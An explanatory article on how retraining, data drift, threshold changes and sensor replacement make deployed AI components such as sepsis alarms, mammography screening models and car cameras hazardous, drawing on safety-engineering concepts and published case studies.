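# Maintenance and Retraining of AI Components as a Source of Accident Hazards

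## Hazards, causes and what counts as maintenance

An AI component is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and the software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Engineers maintain these components in service by retraining them on newer data, updating the programs around them and replacing the cameras or scanners that supply their input. Any of this work can make a component dangerous even if it was safe when it was approved. Deciding to do nothing while the roads or the patients change can also make it dangerous. Safety engineers met the same problem much earlier in factories, aircraft and chemical plants, and their vocabulary also applies to AI components.

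### Hazard, accident and cause

An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm to people, property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that, in unfavourable conditions, leads to an accident. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The release is the hazard, and the accident is the poisoning, which may kill people but happens only if the wind blows towards the houses. Engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not where the town stands, so safety work aims to control the release.

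A causal factor is anything that helps to bring about the hazard, whether or not a part has failed. Suppose the release comes from a burst tank. Moisture gets in, the steel corrodes, and the weakened metal gives way under the operating pressure. The moisture, the corrosion and the pressure are all causal factors, even if the pressure was normal. Suppose also that a technician set the tank's pressure alarm too high while servicing it. The mistake has no effect for months because the pressure never rises far enough to need the alarm. A weakness like this, which goes unnoticed until something exposes it, is a latent condition.

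Slips like the technician's are common. *Maintenance error*, a guidance page for industry from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists wrong set-points among the usual failures, along with disconnected safety features and replacement parts of the wrong specification. The idea of latent weaknesses owes much to James Reason, whose "Swiss cheese" model pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, latent failures in the model come from management and design, while active failures are the errors of front-line workers. Like many maintenance errors, the technician's slip with the alarm fits neither category well, because a front-line worker made it but it then lay dormant like a design flaw.

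The hazard is a car moving too fast and too close to a person to stop. An AI component's failure, such as a detector missing a man in dark clothes, is a causal factor, though it is easy to mislabel it as the hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against the same mistake with "brake failure". An analyst who lists "detector fails" as the hazard will study the detector and may never consider the case where it works but a later program discards its output.

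### How analysts search for hazards

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that every method of hazard analysis assumes some model of how accidents happen, and that this model influences what the analyst finds. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as a burst tank, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, linking them with AND and OR gates. If analysts know how often each part fails, they can calculate how likely the unwanted event is.

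In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to what should happen at each step of a process, which gives deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure". The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, models a system as a set of control loops in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback. Analysts look for commands that create a hazard when they are given, withheld or mistimed, and for feedback that is missing or wrong. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison to date, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. Leveson devised the method, so this claim warrants some caution.

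Their stronger argument is a set of accidents in which no part failed. In one, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the company's cars on Washington State ferries. Nobody could drive them off at the port, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. The trouble came from adding the device to a finished car.

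### Four purposes of maintenance

Safety analysis needs a broad definition of maintenance that covers any work on a system after it enters service, including repair, recalibration, software updates and retraining, as well as the decision to leave such work undone. Software engineers usually classify maintenance by purpose. The definitions below follow the final draft of ISO's international standard *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), and the examples are invented.

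- Corrective maintenance repairs a problem that someone has discovered. A pedestrian detector overlooks people under umbrellas, so its developers add pictures of umbrellas and retrain it.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps the software usable in a changed environment. Electric scooters fill the city, and the developers retrain the detector to recognise their riders.
- Perfective maintenance improves software that already does its job. Passengers dislike needless braking, and the developers retrain to reduce it.
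- Preventive maintenance removes a latent fault before it shows itself in service. Tests in October reveal poor results on snow, and the developers retrain before winter.

The draft defines a fifth kind, additive maintenance, for new functions, though the broader ISO standard it quotes names only these four. The draft also applies maintenance to data as well as code, so it covers training data.

All four examples end in retraining. The categories record why someone did the work, which limits their use for safety, since a change labelled "corrective" can do as much damage as any other. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) used the corrective, adaptive and perfective categories in a study of more than 380,000 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The study used a neural network to classify the messages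 that developers attached to each change. These messages describe what the developer set out to do, which may differ from the change's effect on the model's behaviour.

### What engineers do to a model

An analyst therefore also needs to know what the work changed. Retraining refits all or part of the model on new data or with a new objective. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists the triggers for retraining: a fixed schedule, a fall in performance, a detected change in the data, a change in the systems that supply the data, or someone's decision.

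Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from the existing model, often with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It can serve any of the four purposes. Afdideh and colleagues complain that the term covers anything from updating every parameter to training a small added module. A safety engineer who reads "fine-tuned in March" in a maintenance log therefore can't tell how much of the model changed.

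Recalibration adjusts a sensor, a model's scores or the cut-off for acting on those scores, without changing what the model has learned. It is usually corrective or adaptive. Sensor replacement is corrective if, for example, a camera broke, and perfective if the camera still worked but the new one is sharper. In both cases, the model's input may change even though the model does not.

In continual learning, a model is designed to keep adjusting to new data while in service. Many small changes accumulate, and there may be no clear moment when a new version replaces an old one. In *Tutorial*, an overview of reliability in machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) called model maintenance a largely open area and named two dangers of updating models. New training may make the model forget what it learned earlier, or the model's decisions may influence the data it learns from next, creating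 a feedback loop.

Leaving a model alone also has consequences, which depend on what has changed. *Staying Alive* (2025) reports results for a neural network applied to industrial equipment. The network's mean squared error was about 0.20 on validation data. After a valve leak, the error rose to 1.08 without maintenance, and full fine-tuning, which took under two seconds, brought it back to 0.20. After a loss of condenser efficiency, the error was only 0.23 without maintenance. Always retraining or never retraining would have been wrong for one of the two faults.

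### Why a learned component differs from written code

Organisations already have procedures for software updates and may be tempted to use them for model changes. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) uses the term "procedural flattening" for the danger that a project team will handle a material change to a model as an ordinary update and skip the performance checks it needs. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) goes further and classes retraining as redesign. Whether the law agrees is a separate question, but simple arithmetic can show the technical reason for caution.

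One of the simplest learned models is a straight line fitted by least squares, which means choosing the line with the lowest mean squared error on the examples. Fitting the three examples (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) gives the line y = x, which matches all three exactly. If a fourth example, (4, 8), is added, fitting again to all four gives y = 2.2x − 2. The prediction at x = 4 improves from 4 to 6.8, and the mean squared error over the four examples falls from 4.0 to 1.2, so the new model is better by the usual measure. But the prediction at x = 1, which was correct, drops from 1 to 0.2, even though the data at that point did not change.

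A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than the two that define a line, so a new example need not disturb the old ones as crudely, but it can still disturb them because the same parameters serve many different inputs. Training on pictures of night-time pedestrians, for example, can shift parameters that also help to recognise a cyclist at noon. A change to written code can also break a distant part of the program, but an engineer can compare the two versions line by line and trace which functions depend on the changed lines. She can learn very little from comparing two long lists of parameters about which inputs the new model will handle differently, so she has to run the model to find out.

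### Scores and decision thresholds

Most detectors and classifiers produce a score, and other software acts on it. The decision threshold is the score above which the output triggers an action, such as braking or recalling a patient for further tests.

Suppose a car brakes when its detector scores part of an image above 0.60. A pedestrian in daylight scores 0.90, a pedestrian at dusk 0.65 and a shadow 0.50, so the car brakes for both people but not for the shadow. Retraining then lowers every score by 0.10. The order is unchanged, so the new model passes a test that checks only whether people score higher than shadows. But the pedestrian at dusk now scores 0.55, and the car does not brake. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would fix this without any retraining. An engineer who keeps the old model but raises the threshold to 0.70 to reduce false alarms would cause the same failure.

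Scores are easier to use safely when they match real frequencies, so that about 60% of the patches with a score of 0.60 do contain a person. Afdideh and colleagues use "calibration" to mean bringing a model's expressed confidence into line with how often it is right, so that thresholds can reflect risk. A new model's scores may not match real frequencies, even if the old model's did.

### What an older study of control systems found

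Nobody has a good count of how often changes to AI components after installation cause accidents. Older figures exist for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs machines and chemical processes. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents in which such systems failed, including fatal crushings, amputations and gas releases. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade news item, gives the breakdown. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

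| Primary cause | Share | Incidents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Poor specification is by far the most common cause. Changes after commissioning come second, ahead of design, and together with operation and maintenance they account for 35% of the incidents, or about twelve. Some of those twelve will have been operating errors that involved no maintenance.

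The numbers are weak evidence. The sample is so small that moving two incidents from one row to another would change the ranking. It is also old, since HSE states that the analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. Adelard, a safety consultancy that led a project for HSE on classifying incidents, described plans for a successor with a larger sample, but the 2003 edition kept the old one. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness through case studies, not to estimate rates, and none of the study concerns AI. It supports only the modest conclusion that, in ordinary control systems, changes after commissioning were the primary cause often enough to justify a separate search for hazards from such changes.

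### Four routes to a hazard

For an AI component, that search can follow four routes, according to what has changed.

The data a model receives, or the relation between those data and the truth, may change over time while the model stays the same. Engineers call this drift. The valve leak in *Staying Alive* is an example.

The sensor may change. For example, after a garage replaces a windscreen, the camera behind it may point half a degree lower, so the model receives a different picture of the same street.

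The model itself may change, through retraining or through any other model update, meaning the replacement of the version in service by another.

Lastly, the surrounding software may change: the threshold, the step that resizes the image, or the program that turns a score into a brake command.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes similar distinctions for AI agents that operate ordinary computer programs. It separates maintaining the model from maintaining its environment, where screens are redesigned and new permission prompts appear, and from changes in the wider ecosystem, arguing that a single "update" phase hides too much.

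These routes often combine in one accident, as when drift prompts a retraining that goes wrong. An investigator with recordings can start to separate them by running sensor data recorded before the trouble through the current software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the model or the software around it has changed, and restoring the old versions one at a time will show which. If the outputs match, the cause is in the component's current inputs, and the next thing to check is the sensor.

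## Drift in the conditions around an unchanged model

Drift can make a model unreliable without any change to its software. It takes several forms, and a repair that corrects one can make another worse.

### Three forms of drift

Software in a car might use a camera picture, x, to estimate whether a person on the pavement is about to step into the road. The true outcome, y, is either "steps out" or "stays". P(x) is how often each kind of picture occurs, P(y) is how often people step out, and P(y|x) is how often they step out given a particular picture.

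- Covariate shift: P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The clocks go back, and the car does more of its driving after dark. A person in a dark picture is no likelier to step out than before, but the model now has to judge many more dark pictures, and its training may have included few.
- Prevalence shift, also called label shift: P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, so the people who cross look like those who crossed before. The bus company moves a stop to the far side of the road, and more of the people on the pavement now cross.
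- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes. The city gives pedestrians priority at crossings, and people who would have waited at the kerb now walk straight out. The pictures look the same as before, but the old predictions no longer fit them.

Real events usually fit more than one definition. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group at the UK's medicines regulator. The group uses looser definitions, under which drift is any difference in P(x), P(y) or P(y|x) between two batches of data. By that standard, the moved bus stop counts as all three kinds of drift, since a person pictured at the kerb is now more likely to cross than before. The group also classes a changed decision threshold as concept drift. For safety analysis, it is better to class that change separately as recalibration,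 because an engineer made it on purpose and a log should show when.

In hospitals, drift often starts with a change in what staff do. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so the model learns to treat the order as a warning sign. If a new policy then requires the test more often, an order becomes weaker evidence that a doctor suspects sepsis, and the predictions get worse even though the patients are no different. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, list other causes. Payment rules that treated sepsis differently from other causes of death led to more recorded diagnoses of sepsis, and news of a celebrity's illness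 can bring in patients with few or no symptoms.

### The same alarm with fewer sick patients

Prevalence shift is the easiest form to work through with numbers. Suppose an alarm goes off for 85% of patients who have a condition (85% sensitivity) and stays silent for 85% of those who don't (85% specificity). The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients when the condition becomes rarer.

| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
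|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 85 | 17 |
| False alerts | 135 | 147 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 3 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 39% | 10% |

The model, its sensitivity and its specificity have not changed, but a nurse who answers the alarm now finds a sick patient about 10% of the time, down from about 40%.

The scores also become misleading. Suppose a score of 0.60 was accurate when 10% of patients were ill. A probability of 0.60 is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a patient picked at random had odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence in the patient's record multiplied the odds by 13.5. When only 2% of patients are ill, the starting odds are 1 to 49. The same evidence now gives odds of 13.5 to 49, a probability of about 22%, but the model still outputs 0.60.

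Low prevalence produces ratios like these in practice. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model had 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity, and about one in seven of its alerts (14.5%) was correct.

When a condition becomes rarer, the model misses fewer cases, but staff may stop responding to its alarms. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system at two Duke University hospitals that issued 175,357 alerts, of which nurses ignored 86%. The system had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. The reviewers blame low alert thresholds and a poor fit with nurses' work, not drift, so the case supports only the link between too many alarms and ignored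 ones. When a condition becomes more common, the danger is more direct because the model misses more cases. In the table, a rise from 2% to 10% increases the missed cases from 3 to 15.

### A sepsis alarm early in the pandemic

The best-known case of drift in a working hospital system concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a patient-records software company. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems around the arrival of COVID-19. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

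In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. By their account, this was concept drift, because a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection now often came from a virus.

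The alert counts alone can't establish this, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both papers, so the more cautious wording of the second probably reflects the limits of its data. Neither paper reports harm to a patient. Pausing the alerts stopped the true warnings along with the false ones.

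Drift can also build up over years without a crisis. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates the effect on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied unchanged to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case than before and raise seven more false alarms. Staff would be unlikely to notice a change of that size unless they counted the errors.

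### How detectors look for drift

Engineers can check for drift by testing whether the model's recent inputs have a different distribution from those in a reference period, such as the year of the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input variable at a time, such as patient age. If 30% of patients were under 50 in the reference year and 45% are under 50 this month, the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.15 at age 50. The test finds the largest such gap at any age and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

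A model with dozens of inputs needs dozens of these tests, and some will raise an alarm by chance. Engineers can instead compare the distribution of the model's scores, since each score condenses all the inputs into one number. Neither method requires data on patient outcomes.

The other approach is to wait for the outcomes and track accuracy, sensitivity or calibration directly. This measures what matters for safety, but it is slower.

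Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested whether drift could be detected without using patient outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients who stayed in the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The team trained a neural network to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Its 91 inputs included laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. To look for drift, the team ran two groups of records through a classifier trained on the first group and tested whether its outputs differed between the two groups. They chose this method after trying several on artificial shifts, such as added noise.

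The detector found shifts between age groups but not between men and women. It also found shifts between patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals and those who did not. It found a shift when a model trained on data from community hospitals was applied to patients at academic hospitals, but not the reverse. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer.

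Several of these shifts came with worse predictions. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies above one who survives, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in blood tests, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change.

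The team then simulated 18 months of service, from March 2019 to August 2020, and retrained the model whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or using a locked model, which is never updated, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper reports that AUROC was 0.44 higher than the locked model's during the pandemic. If that is a plain difference, the locked model scored 0.56 or lower, close to guessing, yet the paper also reports values from 0.75 to 0.87 for its model across disease groups. Training on data from more hospitals, by comparison, gained about 0.04. The 0.44 may be a misprint or use a different scale. The finding that retraining helped is more credible than the reported size of the gain, though it comes from a replay of old records in which no doctor acted on the predictions.

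### Why detectors mislead

A statistical test measures how sure we can be that two sets of data differ, not whether the difference is dangerous. The test will flag a trivial change in average age if there are enough records, and may miss a serious change if there are few. In *Staying Alive*, a real fault in a condenser barely affected the industrial network's performance, so an alarm about that fault would have been correct but of little use.

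Concept drift causes the opposite problem. If P(x) and the model both stay the same, the distribution of the model's scores must too. When the city changes its crossing rule, the car's pictures and scores look just as they did the month before, so only outcomes can show that more people are stepping out.

Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, and the detector found no shift. Finlayson and colleagues say this same switch changes what a detectable troponin level means. The Toronto result is hard to interpret because the model may have made little use of troponin, or the meaning of a troponin result may have changed in a way the detector could not pick up.

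Detection also depends on the period chosen. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown, when they used a moving 14-day window.

Tracking outcomes avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Labels arrive late. For example, a two-week prediction of death can't be scored for two weeks, and hospitals need more time to complete their records. Treatment also makes the labels less reliable. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful alert will be recorded as false.

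A performance measure can miss drift. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found that hospital models looked stable by AUROC while other measures showed drift. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a general fall in scores can leave it unchanged while some patients drop below the threshold for an alert.

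Even after a reliable alarm, the engineer has to work out what kind of drift has occurred. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in performance can come from any of the three kinds, and a wrong guess can do harm. Suppose a model correctly gives older patients on a ward an 18% risk and younger patients a 2% risk. Half the patients are older, so the overall rate is 10%. The hospital then moves most of the older patients to another building. Only one in ten of the patients left on the ward is older, and the overall rate falls to 3.6%. This is covariate shift, and every individual score is still correct.

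An engineer who sees only the lower rate might mistake the change for prevalence shift and apply the standard correction, which multiplies everyone's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, here about 0.34. That would cut the older patients' scores from 18% to about 7%. If the alarm goes off at 10%, it would no longer go off for any of them, a hazard that the drift itself had not created. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of methods for medical systems, accordingly treats finding the root cause as a separate step between detecting drift and correcting it.

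### Drift in some patients and not others

A model can pass all these checks for the whole population while getting worse for part of it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at hospitals for US military veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured their performance every quarter for ten years. They left one set of models unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever a detector showed that calibration had worsened across all patients.

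The pneumonia model's accuracy declined for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the new gap between them. The original readmission model's accuracy gap between men and women grew over the years, and recalibration brought it back to about its starting size. Davis and colleagues found cases in which updates narrowed a gap, widened it or made no difference.

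A narrower gap can also mislead. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed steady for women and got worse for men, which made the two groups more alike and therefore counts as fairer by that measure. Men accounted for ten times as many operations as women, and an update aimed at average performance will mostly fit the larger group. The study is exploratory. The researchers used a stricter cut-off than usual but didn't correct for the number of trends they tested, so individual gaps may be chance findings. The wider point, that a single figure for all patients can hide a decline for some of them, does not depend on any one gap.

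### Who is supposed to be watching

Detectors are useful only if someone runs them and acts on the results. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including clinicians, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew about drift and could describe failures, but most of the failures were found by chance. None described a well-resourced maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier the hospital had monitored nothing, and that it first responded by checking each model once a year.

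When asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees tended to name someone else. A computer scientist thought it was not a job for machine learning researchers and doubted that hospital IT teams had the time. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch errors with sending every football player off the pitch except the goalkeeper. Owens and colleagues also suspect that hospitals have a motive not to monitor, since a hospital may escape liability for harm it never knew about. The interviews are consistent with that suspicion but can't prove it.

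One participant had worked in a hospital where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher found that the data made no sense. The participant did not describe the system as AI, but a model that used its results would have received the same wrong numbers.

The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. As a remedy, one participant wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with checks at set intervals. Another pointed to US hospital laboratories, each of which must appoint a director responsible for the testing.

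### Whether drift counts as a maintenance hazard

Blaming maintenance for an accident may seem odd when nobody has touched the model. The changes happened outside the model, when the pandemic changed the patient population and the bus company moved the stop. People also leave countless things undone before any accident, and if every omission counts as a maintenance failure, the term is too broad to help explain why the accident happened.

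When drift in the conditions around a model leads to an accident, omitted maintenance is also a cause if someone was responsible for checking the model, the check would have revealed the problem, and updating the model would have prevented the accident. Similarly, after a crash caused by worn brake pads, an investigator may reasonably blame a missed inspection, even though the pads wore down through ordinary driving.

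The cases above meet these conditions to different degrees. The laboratory system is a strong example, because a routine check of its results could have ended the fault months earlier. Michigan's sepsis alarm is a weak one, because the change was sudden and the hospital acted within weeks, so for most of that time the cause was the pandemic rather than neglect. In the veterans' study, the researchers updated the pneumonia model, but their updates did not include a check on each group of patients. For the industrial condenser, leaving the model alone was reasonable, provided that someone had looked at the error first. The maintenance that people omit is therefore often checking the model and deciding whether to retrain it, rather than the retraining itself.

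The interviews show that the first condition can be hard to apply. A car has an owner, but in many hospitals nobody had the job of monitoring the model, so an investigator could not identify a person who had failed to do it. The investigator would instead have to look at the managers who put the model into service without giving anyone that job.

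## Sensors that are replaced, recalibrated or updated

Most sensor changes begin when someone works on the equipment, for example by installing new software on an X-ray machine or replacing the windscreen in front of a camera, though drift can also happen without anyone touching the system. The result resembles covariate shift, but it is easier to investigate because the change is sudden and a dated work order usually records it.

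The person who replaces or recalibrates a sensor may not know that an AI model depends on it. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in the car industry for *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a report for the US road safety regulator, but could not establish whether repairers and owners realise that a new windscreen can affect driver assistance. Hospitals have a similar gap. Medical physicists regularly test breast X-ray machines but do little routine testing of the image processing, according to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026).

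### How a sensor change reaches the model

- New image processing. A mammography machine sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye. AI products generally work on these processed pictures, because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. A software update can therefore change the model's input while the X-ray hardware stays the same.
- More or less signal, noise or resolution. A higher X-ray dose gives a less noisy picture, which is not always better for a model. In *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), an analysis of 28,278 mammograms, higher exposure went with lower specificity for a group of AI models but not for radiologists.
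- A new position or angle. A camera or radar goes back on the car pointing slightly the wrong way.
- A part from another supplier. Car radars often look out through the bumper, so a replacement bumper of a different thickness can alter the signal.
- A sensor type removed. A manufacturer drops the radar and relies on the camera, and software that used to combine the two has to manage with one.
- Ageing and dirt. Brackets loosen and windscreens get scratched. These changes have no date and no work order, so they behave more like drift.

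### The Scottish breast-screening study

The best-documented case comes from north-east Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI product, Mia, on 55,916 past screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1, and a threshold on that score determines which women to recall for further tests. The images came from five X-ray machines of the same make and model, and the team knew of no differences between them.

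At its standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so the company that makes it used a sample of the local data to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. This revealed that the recall rate on four of the machines had jumped at a certain date and stayed high.

The team found the explanation in the image headers, the technical data stored with each picture. The jumps coincided with an update of the X-ray machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while the AI stayed the same.

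| Monthly recall rate | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

There is good evidence that the update caused the jump. The four machines received it at different times, whereas a change in the women attending would probably have affected them all at once. The first human reader, who looked at the same pictures, did about as well after the update as before. Screening found cancer in only about eight women per 1,000, so nearly all the extra recalls would have been false alarms.

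The remedy was to use two thresholds, 0.2712 for pictures from the old software (version 1.7) and 0.4319 for pictures from the new (version 1.8). A woman whose pictures score 0.35 is therefore recalled if they came from version 1.7 but not if they came from version 1.8. With both thresholds in place, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test data and caught 277 of 303 cancers found at screening. The first reader recalled 5.4% and caught 261.

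Most of the fall from 47.7% to 13.0% came from replacing a standard threshold that had never suited these machines. Only the jump between versions measures the effect of the software update. The study was also retrospective and covered one product at one centre, so no woman was recalled because of Mia. The remedy may be hard to copy, because the company needed data from 16,204 examinations, and then 35 more cancer cases because there were so few after the update. De Vries and colleagues doubt that many centres could gather enough data to do this themselves.

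### One threshold on three makes of machine

In Scotland the scores went up. If a new machine pushes them down instead, the model misses cancers, and this is harder to notice.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The product scores each case from 0 to 100. The team first chose the single threshold, 23, that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity overall, and then chose the best threshold for each machine.

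| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 60 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 33 |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

On the Philips machines, the AI missed more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found. A manager who watched only the share of women flagged might still have thought these machines were doing best, because that share was 5.0%, close to a normal recall rate.

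Lowering the threshold to 16 recovered only four of the twelve missed cancers. If a model cannot separate healthy from diseased tissue in a machine's images, changing the threshold will not solve the problem. Blum and colleagues suspect that the product's training data included too few Philips images, and suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines. At first, neither the programme nor its radiologists knew that the scores differed so much.

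The study compared different women on different machines, not the same machine before and after a change. It included few cancers, and the team tested each threshold on the same data used to choose it, which makes the results look better than they should. Still, one of the six sites replaced its machine during the study, and a site that moved from Siemens to Philips could expect a sudden change of this kind.

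### A live trial with an eight-year-old threshold

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at 12 London screening sites belonging to two services, where it processed 9,266 new cases in the background without affecting anyone's care.

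The team had set the thresholds using older data, mainly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system's recall rates were 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team wanted the AI's rate to exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points, so they changed the thresholds. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, while the human rate was 4.7% at both services. This met the target at the first service, but at the second the AI's rate was still more than five points above the human rate.

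New X-ray machines were probably part of the cause. In the team's earlier retrospective study, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. But human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed, so the trial cannot show how much each factor contributed. The system still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. As in Scotland, the problem was mainly where the threshold was set.

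### How often the machines differ

Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography systems across the UK, covering January 2023 to February 2024. The systems included seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. Siemens machines used from 80% to 150% of the standard dose. One centre used image processing that the audit found nowhere else.

The team also followed 26 Hologic systems from 2011 to 2024. Two to six software versions were in use at any time. One version stayed in use for ten years, and others for only one or two. An AI product that serves the whole country would therefore routinely encounter sensor changes.

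The audit covered settings, not AI scores, so it can't show how many of these differences matter. Some updates probably don't change the images. A hospital may struggle to tell which ones, because manufacturers' release notes are sometimes incomplete and the processing settings in the image header are often codes without a key. The hospital may also be unable to undo an update that causes problems.

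Even in the Scottish case, the version is hard to trace. De Vries and colleagues report a change from version 1.7 to 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues attribute the jump in recalls to version 1.10.0.412. The notes for that version list a higher dose for small breasts and an optional change to how the edge of the breast appears. Either could plausibly affect a model, but they are relevant to Scotland only if the machines there ran that version.

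### Cameras and radars after a repair

A small error in the aim of a car's camera can cause a large error in estimated distance. A camera can estimate the distance to another car from how far below the horizon that car's wheels appear. Suppose the camera is 1.3 metres above the road and the other car is 50 metres ahead, so its wheels are about 1.5 degrees below the horizon. If a garage refits the camera so that it points half a degree too low and skips the recalibration, the wheels appear only 1.0 degree below where the software expects the horizon. The estimated distance rises to about 75 metres, and the car with the camera may brake too late. Some systems correct small errors like this themselves or check the camera against a radar.

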